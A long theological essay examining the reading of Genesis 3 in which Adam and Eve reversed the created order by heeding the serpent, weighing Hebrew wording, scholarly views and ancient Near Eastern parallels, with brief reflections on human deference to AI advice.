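# The Fall as Obedience to a Creature: Genesis 3, Human Rule and Deference to AI

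## The garden story and the claim that it reverses who rules whom

Genesis opens with two accounts of creation, followed by the story of how the first man and woman ate fruit that God had forbidden them and lost their home in the garden of Eden. Christians call this disobedience and its consequences the Fall. The American scholar Marcus Borg points out in Beliefnet's *Reading the Creation Stories Again* (2001) that the term does not occur in the story and that Jews do not usually use it.

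Most retellings treat the Fall as humans disobeying God's order. Some readers see a further fault. The serpent that tempted the woman to eat the fruit was an animal, and God had already put humans in charge of the animals. On this inversion reading, Adam and Eve heeded a creature they should have governed, and so reversed the created order in which God rules humans and humans rule the other creatures. Some Christian writers now apply the idea to people who take direction from artificial intelligence (AI). How far it applies depends on what the reading claims and how much of that is in the story.

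### The story

In Genesis 1 God makes the plants, then the fish and birds, then the land animals, and humans last. He tells humans to be fruitful and multiply, as he has told the fish and birds, but he also tells them to subdue the earth and have dominion over the fish, the birds, the cattle, the wild animals and "every creeping thing that creeps upon the earth" (1:26–28). Dominion here means rule over other living things. In *Yes, we should play God*, the English New Testament scholar Tom Wright (2020) describes it as God delegating his own power to his human creatures.

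The second account, in Genesis 2, has a different order, with the man made first. God forms him from dust, breathes life into him and places him in a garden to work it and guard it (2:15). God lets him eat from every tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and tells him he will die if he eats from that one. God then says that it is not good for the man to be alone. He forms the animals and birds from the ground and brings them to the man, who names each one, but none of them makes a suitable partner (2:18–20). So God makes a woman from one of the man's ribs. By then God has already given the prohibition, and Genesis has no scene in which he repeats it to her. The biblical scholar Cynthia Chapman (2019), in *The Breath of Life*, suggests that she may know it only through the man.

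Genesis 3 opens with the serpent, "the craftiest of all the beasts of the field" in Chapman's translation, asking the woman whether God has really forbidden them every tree in the garden. She replies that God has forbidden only the one in the middle, and adds that they may not even touch it. The serpent tells her that they will not die, and that God knows the fruit will open their eyes and make them like God, knowing good and evil. The woman sees that the tree is good for food, pleasing to look at and desirable for making one wise. She eats and gives some to the man, who is with her, and he eats. Their eyes open, and they discover that they are naked (3:1–7).

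When God questions them, the man blames the woman and the woman blames the serpent. God sentences all three. He curses the serpent beyond every other animal: it will crawl on its belly and eat dust, and there will be lasting enmity between its offspring and the woman's. The woman will suffer pain in childbirth, and her husband will rule over her. God tells the man that because he listened to his wife and ate from the tree, the ground is cursed, and he will labour for his food until he returns to the dust (3:14–19). God then expels them from the garden.

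### The image of God as a royal office

God grants humans dominion in the same statement in which he decides to make them "in his image", and the meaning of that phrase affects how serious it would be for them to let an animal lead. For most of Christian history theologians located the image in the rational mind. J. Richard Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, reports that most biblical scholars now prefer a royal reading, in which being God's image means being appointed to rule on his behalf. The evidence comes from Israel's neighbours, the Egyptians and Mesopotamians, who called certain kings "the image" of particular gods and believed that the gods ruled the nation through them. CBE International's *The Image of God as a Statement of Mutuality* includes an Egyptian text in which the god Amon-Re addresses Pharaoh Amenhotep III as his beloved son and his image. Assyrian kings also set up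 statues of themselves in lands they had conquered. *“Image of God” as eco-theological premise?* describes the king as the image of the god and the statue as the image of the king. Middleton thinks the living king's title is the closer parallel to Genesis. There, all of humanity, male and female, holds that title, and the earth and its animals take the place of the king's subjects. The gardening also fits the royal reading, since Mesopotamian kings were in charge of the irrigation that farming depended on.

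Not all scholars accept the royal reading. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth, in his later work, understood the image as a capacity for relationship with God and other people, and the biblical scholar James Barr thought that Genesis deliberately leaves the phrase unspecified. These objections weaken the inversion reading only somewhat, because God grants humans dominion in 1:26–28 whatever "image" means. The royal reading adds the idea of an office. If humans exist to rule for God, they fail at their purpose when they let an animal direct them.

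### The argument in steps

The inversion reading comes down to a short argument:

1. God placed humans over the animals.
2. The serpent was one of the animals.
3. The humans acted on the serpent's word and against God's.
4. So they gave up their office as well as breaking a command.

The American Old Testament scholar Meredith Kline made the claim unusually bluntly to his students in a lecture recorded in *Dr. Meredith Kline, Prologue, Lecture 21* (2012). He says an animal comes to the humans "acting like he was the peer, the equal or even the superior", and neither of them objects. Kline thinks the damage is complete at that point, and he calls the eating of the fruit an "anti-climax".

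The claim that humans rank above animals rests on the grant of dominion in Genesis 1 and, for many commentators, on the naming of the animals. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* (2026) quotes several commentators, including Victor Hamilton, who takes the naming as the first exercise of the authority God had granted, and H. L. Ellison, who cites two passages in 2 Kings where a foreign king installs a ruler in Jerusalem and renames him. But Working Preacher's *Creation and Fall* stresses that in Genesis 2, taken by itself, the human receives no dominion, only the task of serving the ground. The argument therefore takes its premise about rank mainly from one creation account and its serpent from the other, so it works best for readers who take the chapters as a single story.

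The serpent appears to be one of the animals, since the narrator compares it with the other beasts. The fourth-century Syriac theologian Ephrem argues in his *Commentary on Genesis* that it was craftier only than the dumb animals under human control, and that it was a fool compared with Adam, who had named them all. But Ephrem and Kline both believe that Satan spoke through the serpent, which makes its rank harder to determine.

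The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to doubt. The serpent never gives an order. It asks a question, then asserts what the fruit will do and why God has withheld it. Obedience, in the sense of acting on another's direction because one treats it as having authority, seems too strong a word for the woman's response. Deference, which is accepting another's judgment in place of one's own, comes closer, but she also looks at the tree for herself before she eats. Ephrem concludes that her own greed defeated her and that the couple used the serpent's advice as an excuse. Chapman reads the story very differently but also finds her attending to her own desires at that moment, with no thought for God, the serpent or the man. The woman's own explanation to God, that the serpent deceived her (3:13), counts against both readings. So does her belief that the tree could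 make her wise, which she could hardly have formed just by looking at it.

The claim that the man deferred to an animal is even weaker. He does not speak with the serpent and takes the fruit from his wife, so if he deferred to the serpent, he did so only through her.

A ruler can also take advice from a subordinate and still rule. *The question of trust* pictures the snake approaching "Queen Eve" as though she were the proper authority on earth. Wright, writing about power more generally, recalls Joseph at Pharaoh's court and Daniel in Babylon, subordinates whose wisdom their kings recognised and used. Pharaoh still ruled after he took Joseph's advice. To show a reversal, then, a defender of the inversion reading needs more than the fact that the humans listened. Kline looks for it in their failure to rebuke a subordinate that contradicted their sovereign.

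The claim that humans "gave up their office" is safer if it means that they failed to exercise it, not that they lost it. Genesis 5:1 and 9:6 still describe humans as bearing God's image after the first sin, and Wright finds the gift of dominion reaffirmed in Psalm 8. *N. T. Wright’s The Day the Revolution Began* (2016) quotes Wright's broader version of the idea, in which humans turned from God to idols, by which he means "forces within the creation", and so gave those forces power over themselves. On that account, obeying the serpent is an early case of something people still do.

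Some versions of the reversal add a ranking of husband over wife. Kline counts this ranking among the arrangements that the serpent upset by approaching the woman first, and Ephrem imagines Eve eating before Adam "so that she might become head over her head". A reader can accept all four steps while rejecting this ranking, but older commentary often combines the two ideas.

### A broken command, a reversed rank and a neglected task

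People who describe the Fall as a reversal often make three accusations at once: that Adam and Eve broke a command, reversed a rank, and neglected a task. Kline rightly lists these failures separately, since each could occur without the others and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The man and woman indisputably broke God's command. God asks the man about it directly and repeats the command when he passes sentence. They could also have broken it without the serpent. Ephrem thinks the tree's beauty alone would have made the couple struggle with their greed, and if the woman had picked the fruit out of appetite, she would have disobeyed God without trusting a lower creature's word.

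Genesis contains no such plain statement about the reversed rank. God never tells the man or the woman that it was wrong to listen to an animal. He rebukes the man for listening to his wife, and he puts the serpent below every other beast, which would suit a creature that had risen above its rank, but the reader has to infer that this was the offence. It is also unclear what exactly the offence would be. Suppose the serpent had recommended figs from a permitted tree and the woman had taken the advice. She would have followed an animal without disobeying God. That would still be a sin if taking direction from a lower creature is wrong in itself, but not if the fault lay in preferring the serpent's word to God's. Genesis has no case like this, because the only advice the serpent gives goes against a command.

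The neglected task is guarding the garden. In Chapman's account, the man stands by while the serpent misquotes an instruction that only the man had heard from God. He had the knowledge and authority to correct it, and his silence is his failure as a guard. She thinks this also explains why God convicts him of listening to his wife when, as far as the narrator reports, she has not said a word to him. Kline gives Adam a more warlike duty, which was to confront the serpent, condemn it and hand it over to God for judgment. Ephrem doubted that the garden needed guarding, since no thief was trying to get in and Adam could not have walked round it anyway. He concluded that Adam had only the commandment to keep. If Ephrem is right, the neglected task is just the broken command. Even if he is wrong, neglect is a different fault from reversal, because failing to guard against the serpent does not put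 it in charge.

In his 1967 book *On Not Leaving It to the Snake*, which a 2017 blog essay of the same title discusses, the American theologian Harvey Cox argued that the deepest human failing is sloth, meaning "his unwillingness to be everything man was intended to be". In Cox's account, Eve failed in this way by letting the snake tell her what to do. Borg describes the same idea as living by somebody else's agenda. This is the closest view to the inversion reading, but Cox's objection would apply whatever the adviser's rank.

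### Other accounts of the first sin

Cox was arguing against the best-known rival account, which says that the sin was pride and that the couple wanted to be like God and claimed a place that belongs to him alone. Bible Gateway's *The fall of man* traces the sin to distrust, saying that the serpent first made God look selfish and the humans disobeyed once they stopped believing that he meant them well. Others think they grasped at knowledge God had reserved for himself. *Original Sin or Original Sinfulness?* (2009) supports this by observing that God expels them for fear of what they will take next, not for the transgression itself. Another account says they were children who were not ready for what they took. Ephrem attributes this view to pagans and replies that God would not have given infants a law.

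Some of these explanations combine easily. The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann defines original sin as both the presumption to be like God and the sloth of failing to be his image on earth. Both fit the serpent scene, since the woman tries to rise above her rank by taking advice from a creature ranked below her. Borg doubts that anyone can tell which explanation the storyteller intended, if any.

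The choice of account matters a good deal for any lesson about AI, because the fault lies in different conduct in each. If the first sin was pride, the warning applies mainly to people who build AI in the hope of godlike power, and hardly applies to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. If it was distrust, the issue is whose word deserves belief, and a system with a good record might deserve it. If it was grasping at knowledge, what people use the system to find out matters more than whether they defer to it. If the trouble was immaturity, that suggests waiting until people are ready. Only the inversion reading makes the user's deference the central concern.

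Whether a user is wrong to follow a machine's advice depends on the accusation. If the accusation is breaking a command, it holds only when the advice conflicts with something God requires. If it is neglecting a task, the user can correct this by delegating properly, which means handing work over while keeping the authority to set its aim, check it and take it back. Only the accusation of reversing rank would count against following advice that is sound, permitted and carefully checked, and God never makes that accusation in Genesis 3.

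## What the Hebrew wording and structure support

Genesis 3 never explicitly accuses the humans of reversing rank, so the case for that reading depends on the narrator's wording and the order of the narrative. The Hebrew puts the serpent among the creatures that humans are meant to rule, and the serpent leads the conversation. But the chapter's only rebuke for listening comes when God rebukes the man for listening to his wife.

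### Ruling, working and keeping

The Hebrew verbs in the grant of dominion (1:28) are *kābaš*, to subdue, and *rādâ*, to rule. The Biblical Research Institute's *Man And Woman In Genesis 1-3* notes that God gives both tasks to the man and the woman alike. Both verbs are forceful, but the American Old Testament scholar Richard Hess (2005), in *Genesis 1-3*, softens them by comparing Joshua 18:1, which uses *kābaš* for land that Israel has taken and must now look after. Even on this reading, the animals are in the humans' charge, and a steward does not normally take direction from what he looks after.

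The serpent belongs with those animals. The narrator's phrase in 3:1, "beast of the field", recalls 2:19, where God forms the beasts of the field and brings them to the man. In *Is Genesis 3 a Fall Story?* (1994), the American Lutheran scholar Terence Fretheim accordingly treats the serpent as one of the creatures God has just formed. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* quotes a stronger claim from Gordon Wenham, author of a 1987 commentary on Genesis 1–15, that in the garden story "the serpent represents the animals". If Wenham is right, the scene concerns humans and animals in general. Genesis 3:14 fits this reading less well, because God curses the serpent beyond every other beast and so separates it from the animals it is supposed to represent.

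The man's two tasks in 2:15 are to work the garden (*ʿābad*) and to keep or guard it (*šāmar*). Chapman's view that he failed as a guard draws on a study of these verbs by Catherine McDowell. Chapman reports that they occur together elsewhere only in Numbers, where they describe the Levites who serve at Israel's portable sanctuary and guard it. McDowell concludes that the man was something like a royal priest, running the garden for God. The end of the story gives some support to her conclusion. God sends the man out to work the ground (3:23) but posts cherubim, winged heavenly beings, to guard (*šāmar* again) the way to the tree of life (3:24), so the humans keep the farming but lose the guard duty. This is good evidence that the man neglected a task, but not that the order of rank was reversed.

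Hess finds a hint of rule in the man's name. Throughout Genesis 2 he is called "the man", with the article, which Hess takes as a title of office, like "the man of Tob" in 2 Samuel 10:6, a local leader who appears beside a king. The parallel is imperfect, since Samuel uses *ʾîš* for "man" and the garden story uses *ʾādām*.

Readers who argue for dominion in Genesis 2 more often point to the naming of the animals, and Chapman adds a detail that supports them. God forms both the man and the animals from the ground. He then breathes into the man, who becomes "a living being". In the animals' case, the man gives each one its name where the breath should come, and the phrase "living being" follows. In her view his naming completes them as God's breath completed him. Hess sees no authority in the naming. He thinks the man is sorting the animals, much as God separated light from darkness and sea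 from land in Genesis 1, and he observes that Genesis never describes the naming as an act of rule. Walker-Jones takes the naming to mean that Adam understood the animals as kin. Since all three explanations are credible, the naming by itself is weak evidence of dominion.

### The two creation accounts

The verb *rādâ* does not occur in Genesis 2–3. The only statement about ruling in those chapters is God's sentence on the woman, that her husband will rule over her (3:16), and it uses a different verb, *māšal*. Many scholars would expect this because they assign Genesis 1:1–2:4a to a priestly source, P, and the garden story to another source, J, whose writer calls God YHWH. Hess's *Genesis 1-2 in Its Literary Context* calls the idea of two separate narratives an axiom of traditional source criticism, the study of the older documents behind the biblical books. On the usual dating, J is older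 than P. If so, whoever first told the serpent story could not have meant it as the reversal of a decree in Genesis 1, because nobody had written that decree yet.

The usual reply is that readers have Genesis, not its sources. Whoever joined the accounts put the grant of dominion first, so anyone who reads the book in order already knows that humans are supposed to rule the serpent when it speaks. Hess adds that Genesis 1–11 often tells something twice with a different emphasis. He says the first account presents God as maker of everything, and the second describes the man's home, work and companion in detail. He therefore sees the garden as the place where humans take up the responsibility that God announces in 1:28.

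I think this reply succeeds for a claim about the finished book, but it cannot show what the first storyteller intended. Scholars also disagree about whether one account was written to correct the other, and an editor may have kept two views side by side without wanting readers to blend them. Jews and Christians who read Genesis as scripture generally care most about the finished book, so the objection is a much smaller problem for them than for a historian.

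Without Genesis 1, a reader could still argue that the serpent had overstepped, but hardly that God had appointed humans to govern it. The serpent is one of the animals, none of which was a suitable partner for the man, so it belongs to a different class of creature from the woman. God also tells the serpent that the woman's offspring will strike its head (3:15).

### The order of the scenes

The American scholar Jerome Walsh (1977), in *Genesis 2:4b-3:24*, analysed the garden story as a single literary design. Wenham followed him in dividing it into seven scenes that mirror one another around the eating of the fruit. Bible Portal carries study notes based on Wenham's outline, which runs as follows:

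| Verses | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2:5–17 | God makes the man and the garden | God; the man is passive |
| 2:18–25 | God makes the animals and the woman | Mainly God; the man has a small part; the woman and animals are passive |
| 3:1–5 | The serpent talks with the woman | Serpent and woman |
| 3:6–8 | They eat and hide | Woman and man |
| 3:9–13 | God questions them | God, man and woman |
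| 3:14–21 | God passes sentence | Mainly God; the man has a small part; the woman and serpent are passive |
| 3:22–24 | God expels them | God; the man is passive |

This outline supports the inversion reading more than any single word does. The animals are passive when God brings them to the man. In the next scene one of them starts a conversation about what God has said, and it is silent again when God passes sentence. God speaks in every scene except the two in the middle, where the serpent talks and the humans eat.

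But the woman is also passive, then active, then passive, so the outline equally supports the reading that the fault lay in her taking the lead. Walsh called the man the highest of the creatures and the woman "subordinated to him". The Biblical Archaeology Society criticises him for this, and for mentioning none of the feminist studies of the story that had appeared several years earlier. Some of the pattern also comes from the dialogue, since a character has to be active to talk.

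The order in which God deals with the offenders has prompted similar arguments. The serpent speaks first, then the woman acts, then the man. God questions the man and then the woman, and he sentences the serpent, the woman and the man. A defender of the inversion reading might say that God questions the highest-ranking offender first because he is calling to account those he left in charge. Hess has a simpler explanation. The questioning reverses the order in which the characters appeared, as is common in Hebrew narrative, and the man was the one who had heard the command from God. Patheos' *Rethinking Order in Genesis* reports a similar view from Richard Davidson, an Adventist Old Testament scholar, who compares the scene to a trial. The man blames the woman, so God questions her next. Davidson notes that the order reverses again for the sentences. If God questioned the offenders from highest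 rank to lowest, he would have to be sentencing them from lowest to highest, and it is hard to see why he would switch.

God never questions the serpent. That might mean that an animal does not have to answer for itself as humans do, but God might also have stopped asking because the woman had already blamed the serpent.

The content of the sentences is better evidence than their order. Chapman finds that each has one part about the creature's purpose and another that restores order to its relationships. In Chapman's reading, the serpent had presumed to be above the other animals, high enough to talk with the woman, so God puts it below them and ends its friendship with her. Fretheim also describes the sentence as a loss of status within creation, but he ties that loss to the effects of what the serpent did and does not accuse it of climbing above its rank.

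### Listening to a voice

In Chapman's literal translation of 3:17, God reproaches the man because "you have listened to the voice of your woman" and "you have eaten from ...". This is the only place in the chapter where God reproaches anyone for listening, so it matters what the phrase means and whom the man listened to.

The verb is *šāmaʿ*. Blue Letter Bible counts 1,159 places where the King James Version translates it, 785 of them as "hear", 196 as "hearken" and 81 as "obey". The surrounding words usually show which sense is meant. The verb is often followed by the preposition *bĕ-* and "voice", a combination that Zondervan Academic says commonly means "obey". Its example is Pharaoh, who has heard God's demand but refuses to "hear his voice". Rebekah uses the same phrase when she tells Jacob to carry out her plan to cheat his brother (27:8). TIPs' *obedience / obey*, a guide for Bible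 translators, recommends "do" or "obey" there because she wants Jacob to act on her words.

In 3:17 the preposition is *lĕ-*, which is slightly different but can have the same force. In Judges 2:20 God uses it to complain that Israel has not obeyed him. It also appears in Genesis 16:2, where Abram listens to the voice of his wife Sarai and has a child with her servant Hagar. Jonathan Sacks, in *The Meanings of Shema*, classes that verse under "to respond in action", the sense he considers closest to obeying. So the man's offence was doing what his wife wanted, not merely listening to her. The wording is somewhat ironic, because the man has just told God "I heard the sound of you" (3:10), and Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* notes that the same Hebrew word could mean that he had obeyed.

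The Hebrew expression "listened to the voice of" can describe either obeying a superior's order or going along with a suggestion. In Genesis 16:2, it describes Abram acting on a proposal from Sarai, who had no formal authority over him. Its use in 3:17 is therefore compatible with both obedience and deference, and does not show that the man treated his wife as an authority.

God also does not object in principle to a husband heeding his wife. When Sarah later wants Hagar sent away, God tells Abraham to do whatever she says (21:12), and the Hebrew is again "listen to her voice". Sefaria's *Listen to Me* includes this verse among its texts on listening. Eden differs because the man listened when God had commanded otherwise, and God mentions the command in the same sentence as the listening.

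This is a difficulty for the inversion reading. Neither God nor the narrator describes the woman as listening to the serpent's voice anywhere in the chapter, and she herself says that it deceived her. One can extend God's reproach of the man to her by analogy. If he was wrong to heed his wife against God's command, she was wrong to heed the serpent against it. That seems fair to me, but the resulting principle is that nobody's word should outweigh God's, which would hold even if the adviser were an angel.

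The way the serpent speaks makes it even harder to read the woman's act as obedience. Its first words may not be a question. *The Serpent's Lie* (First Things, 2013) says that many modern scholars take them as an unfinished clause, which Robert Alter translates "Though God said, you shall not eat from any tree of the garden—". The woman breaks in to correct it. Fretheim stresses that the serpent only talks, and neither forces her nor holds out the fruit. *The Serpent's Lie* gives it a more active part, because the woman has spoken vaguely of a tree in the middle of the garden, where the tree of life also stands, and the serpent has to direct her attention to the one that gives knowledge. On this account, the serpent gives her some guidance but still no order.

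One sign in the Hebrew suggests that the woman followed the serpent's lead. Everywhere else in the story the narrator calls God "YHWH Elohim", usually translated "the LORD God". In their conversation the serpent and the woman say only "Elohim", the general word for God. Wenham thinks the narrator withholds the fuller name because it suggests a God who made a covenant with his people, whereas the god these two are discussing is secretive and restrictive. The serpent also changes God's singular "you" to a plural, and the woman replies in the plural. She seems to be adopting the serpent's way of talking about God. Chapman's explanation is instead that God has never spoken directly to either of them, so both speak of him at second hand. The shared vocabulary fits well with the woman deferring to the serpent, but it does not prove that she did.

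In the wider Bible, taking direction from an animal is evidently not always a sin. In Numbers 22, Balaam's donkey sees an angel that he has missed and refuses to go on, and the angel tells him that the donkey saved his life. A reader who appeals to the finished Bible for the grant of dominion cannot reasonably ignore this story. The theologian Nik Ansell (2022) suggests that biblical wisdom may be the art of hearing God's voice in the voice of creation, and he is even willing to trust the serpent "within limits".

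### Sin at Cain's door

The strongest verbal support for the inversion reading may come from the next chapter. Cain is angry that God has preferred his brother's offering, and God warns him that sin is crouching at the door. Its desire is for him, "but you must master it" (4:7). Hebrew writers commonly use the verb for crouching, *rābaṣ*, of animals lying down, and in 49:9 it describes a lion. So in the first story after the expulsion, something like an animal threatens a human, and God tells him to rule it. The inversion reading would have stronger support if God had given the same instruction about the serpent.

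Scholars usually assign Genesis 4 to J as well, so the objection about sources does not apply to this evidence. The evidence is still limited, because sin is only figuratively an animal here and Cain's danger comes from his own anger, not from an adviser. The verb for ruling is also *māšal*, as in 3:16, not the *rādâ* of 1:28.

The closest parallel to God's warning to Cain in 4:7 is his sentence on the woman in 3:16. In *Male-Female Equality and Male Headship*, the American pastor Raymond Ortlund compares the two Hebrew lines, which are nearly identical. The woman's desire will be for her husband, and he will rule over her; sin's desire is for Cain, and he must rule over it. Ortlund concludes that the woman will want to control her husband as sin wants to control Cain. Anyone who uses 4:7 to support the inversion reading therefore has to explain its resemblance to 3:16, which raises the argument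 about men and women.

### Barr, Moberly and whether the serpent was right

James Barr denied that the chapter describes a fall in the traditional sense. According to SCM Press' summary of his book, *Garden of Eden and the Hope of Immortality* (2012), he argued in lectures given in 1990 that the chapter tells how humans briefly had a chance of immortality and lost it. God drives the couple out so that they cannot eat from the tree of life as well (3:22). Barr observed that the words "sin", "disobedience" and "rebellion" do not occur in the story, and that the rest of the Hebrew Bible never refers back to it. He also thought that humans were imperfect from the beginning, so they had no perfect state to fall from.

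Fretheim, who wrote partly in reply, is not persuaded. He says the Old Testament rarely refers back to anything in Genesis, and nobody thinks the near-sacrifice of Isaac in Genesis 22 is unimportant because later books do not cite it. A story can show disobedience without using the noun. Imperfect people are also not bound to sin. Hess, in a review of *The Garden of Eden and the Hope of Immortality*, complains that Barr's solutions need more careful work on the passages themselves. One can also accept Barr's main point without giving up the Fall. Middleton (2018), in *Death and the Curse in the Garden of Eden*, holds that God made humans mortal, with the possibility of eternal life, and that they lost this possibility through sin.

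Barr's account of the motive is harder to reconcile with the inversion reading than his view of immortality is. He thinks the couple acted out of attraction, curiosity and carelessness, not rebellion. In a passage that Scriptural Mormonism (2022) reproduces, he imagines a house with a red switch and a notice forbidding anyone to touch it. An imposing official in a uniform and gilded cap tells the owner that the notice means nothing and that the electricity will probably run better with the switch thrown. The owner throws it, and the house burns down.

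Barr's example illustrates deference well, but the official's uniform gives the householder a reason to believe him, and the serpent has no such sign of authority. If Genesis 1 is in view, the humans have authority over the serpent, so they have less excuse than the householder. An example closer to the inversion reading would have the householder's dog recommend the switch. The storyteller may not have intended anyone to notice this inversion, however, since the woman shows no surprise that an animal is talking to her.

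The serpent's advice is also more accurate than one might expect. The humans' eyes do open, and God himself says that the man "has become like one of us" (3:22). God had warned that they would die on the day they ate, yet Adam lives to be 930 (5:5). The English theologian R. W. L. Moberly discussed the problem in *Did the serpent get it right?* (1988) and returned to it in *Did the Interpreters Get it Right?* (2008), a reply to Barr. There he agrees with Barr that "lie" is the wrong word for God's warning, even though the death it threatens does not seem to follow.

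Several readings would make God's warning of death true. Hess takes "death" as a metaphor, as in Deuteronomy 30, where Moses sets life and death before Israel as two ways of living. On this reading, the couple die in that they lose the garden, their ease with each other and their closeness to God. Fretheim calls the serpent a truth-teller, though perhaps not of the whole truth. He adds that God had not told the humans everything either, and that they had to decide whether to trust God anyway.

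If the serpent was mostly right, the humans could have checked its claims and still eaten, so failing to check was not their mistake. The inversion reading emphasizes whose word should have counted with them. Fretheim's explanation, that they stopped trusting God, fits the same facts without ranking creatures. If Hess is right about death, however, the serpent misled them about what mattered most, and the woman was right to say it deceived her.

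### Whether the man ranks above the woman

Some readers see the created order as a hierarchy of God, man, woman and animal. The story reverses this order, with the animal directing the woman, the woman directing the man, and God coming last. This reading accounts for 3:17 better than any other version of the reversal, because it makes the man's fault in listening to his wife part of the reversal.

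Ortlund is among the best-known defenders of male "headship". He holds that God made men and women equal in his image but gave the man the primary responsibility for leading the couple in a direction that honours God. He distinguishes this from domination, which he condemns. He admits that Genesis never states the idea, but he finds hints of it. God calls the human race "man", makes the man first and makes the woman as his helper. The man names her, as he named the animals. After they eat, God calls the man to account first, and tells only the man that he will return to dust. Ortlund describes the Fall as an "occasion of sex role reversal", in which the woman took the lead and the man let her.

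The American scholar Phyllis Trible had already argued the opposite in two articles from 1973 and a 1978 book, all listed in Biblical Archaeology Society's *Eve and Adam*. She thought that the first human was neither male nor female until God made the woman. She also denied that the Hebrew word for "helper", *ʿēzer*, implies a lower rank, since the Bible often uses it of God. She saw the husband's rule as a result of sin. Chapman and Hess reject a sexless first human because the narrator still calls the man *hāʾādām* after the woman exists. But Hess agrees with Trible that the woman is a companion, neither above the man nor below him.

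On the helper, Ortlund answers that even God stoops when he helps, as a father comes down to his child's level to help with homework. But the father is still in charge of the child. The example shows that helping can be humble but gives no reason to think the helper ranks lower.

His argument from the order of creation has a similar weakness. In Genesis 1 the animals come before the humans, and nobody concludes that animals outrank humans. Hess adds that God repeatedly prefers younger sons in Genesis, and that *Atrahasis*, a Babylonian creation poem from a strongly patriarchal society, mentions the woman before the man. Hess reads the husband's rule in 3:16 as a description of life after the Fall. He says the verse no more commands husbands to rule than the next lines, about thorns and thistles, forbid weed killer. Davidson (2024), in *Mosaic of Meaning*, likewise argues for full equality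 before the Fall.

In *Equality with and without Innocence*, Duncan defended Ortlund's side against Hess. Hess replied that Duncan had not addressed any of the arguments from the Hebrew.

Hess may still go too far when he says that Genesis 1–3 assumes no ranking of the sexes. Chapman, who has no interest in defending headship, finds male authority throughout the story. God breathes into the man directly, speaks the command to him in the singular and holds him responsible for what he failed to say. She concludes that the story is an ancient explanation of why men came to speak for God while women had to trust them or work things out alone. A reader can accept this as a description of the storyteller's world without adopting it as a rule.

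Either way, the inversion reading does not need the four-link chain. In a simpler version, God gave the man and the woman rule over the animals together, and together they let an animal's word count for more than God's. The wording supports this version. God gives rule to both of them in 1:28, the serpent addresses them with a plural "you", the man is with the woman when she eats (3:6), and both of them eat. Hess rejects any ranking of husband over wife but says that Genesis explicitly ranks God, people and the rest of creation, which is the only ranking this version requires. Faithroot's *Fall and Judgement* (2021), whose writer believes in male leadership in marriage and the church, also warns against a rigid four-link chain because men and women exercise dominion over the creatures together.

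This version has to give up the argument that naming shows rule. If the man ruled the animals because he named them, then he also ruled the woman, since he names her in 2:23. Ortlund makes this argument. Anyone who wants to place the animals below both humans without placing the woman below the man does better to rely on 1:26–28, which makes the reading depend even more on Genesis 1.

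## Whether the serpent was an animal or a higher being

The dominion God grants in Genesis 1 covers animals but not angels, so the inversion reading works only if the serpent was an animal. If it was an angel or some other heavenly being, the humans may have listened to someone wiser and stronger than themselves, which is often sensible. They would still have broken God's command, but it would be much harder to accuse them of reversing the created order.

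*Snake or Seraph?* (Gonzales, 2020) surveys the main answers. Some scholars see an ordinary talking animal of the kind found in folk tales, and others see a symbol. Most older Christian commentators believed that Satan spoke through a real snake. Gonzales, an American Baptist theologian, thinks "the serpent" is a title for a supernatural being. The symbolic answer would rule out the inversion reading. The Jewish scholar Umberto Cassuto, for example, took the conversation as a parable about an argument in the woman's own mind, which would leave no other creature for her to defer to.

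### Snakes in Mesopotamia and Egypt

Israel's neighbours also had a story about a snake and a lost chance to escape death. It is in the Babylonian epic of Gilgamesh, and ETANA's *The Flood Story in the Gilgamesh Epic* gives the tablet in Andrew George's translation. Uta-napishti, who survived a great flood, tells the hero Gilgamesh about a prickly underwater plant that restores youth. Gilgamesh ties stones to his feet, sinks to the bottom and pulls it up. On the way home, while he bathes in a pool, a snake smells the plant, carries it off and sheds its skin as it goes. Gilgamesh sits down and weeps. Unlike the serpent in Genesis, this snake never speaks or gives advice.

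The god Ea is a closer match for the serpent's part in the conversation. Spectrum's *The Story of the Fall* (2013) compares the serpent's cunning with that of Ea, the Babylonian god of magic, who usually helped humans against the other gods. But in one myth he advises a man, Adapa, to refuse the food and water he will be offered in heaven. Adapa obeys and misses his chance of immortality. Ea gives better advice in the Gilgamesh tablet. The gods have sworn to keep the coming flood secret, so Ea repeats their plan to a reed fence, and Uta-napishti overhears it and builds a boat. Afterwards the god Enlil makes Uta-napishti and his wife "like us gods".

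The story of Ea and Uta-napishti has much in common with Genesis 3, where the serpent tells humans something God has kept from them and they become like God in one respect. But Uta-napishti calls Ea his master and is right to obey him. If the serpent is based on a figure like Ea, the first audience may have thought that the woman was listening to a superior. The writer may also have deliberately demoted that figure. In Gonzales's summary, the Jewish commentator Nahum Sarna observes that the serpent in Genesis is only a mortal creature, too insignificant to speak in God's presence.

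Smith (2015), in *The Divining Snake*, proposes ophiomancy, or divination by watching snakes, as a different background for the serpent. Mesopotamian scribes collected hundreds of snake omens, and forty-odd of them concern a snake acting in front of a man and a woman. Many depend on the calendar. TierOmina, an online edition of Mesopotamian animal omens, includes a series for successive months that begin "If a snake stares at a man". Smith argues that readers who knew of this practice would have understood the serpent as communicating what was in YHWH's mind, if not what he wanted. He also translates "good and evil" as "good fortune and ill fortune", which would make the forbidden knowledge something like foresight. The Hebrew word for snake, *nāḥāš*, shares its consonants with a verb for practising divination. Joseph's steward uses that verb to describe his master's silver cup (44:5), and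 Deuteronomy 18:10 forbids the practice.

If Smith is right, the serpent could be a low-ranking animal and still know something that humans did not. That does not make it an authority, since a diviner who reads a snake's movements is not obeying the snake. But in the omens a human expert decides what the snake's behaviour means, whereas in Eden the serpent itself tells the woman what God knows and why he has kept it from her. Against the background Smith describes, the woman's mistake might be that she let the serpent interpret God for her, when a human should have done the interpreting.

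In Egyptian religion, snakes were often protectors. The pharaoh wore a cobra on his forehead, and Karen Joines's study of serpent symbolism, which Gonzales cites, describes winged and crowned serpents standing upright beside Tutankhamun's throne. She compares them with the seraphim, the winged beings who attend God's throne in Isaiah 6. Book of Mormon Central, a Latter-day Saint organisation, also mentions the harvest goddess Thermuthis, whom Egyptians depicted as a snake or a woman with a snake's head. But Egyptians also feared Apopis, a giant serpent that attacked the sun god every night.

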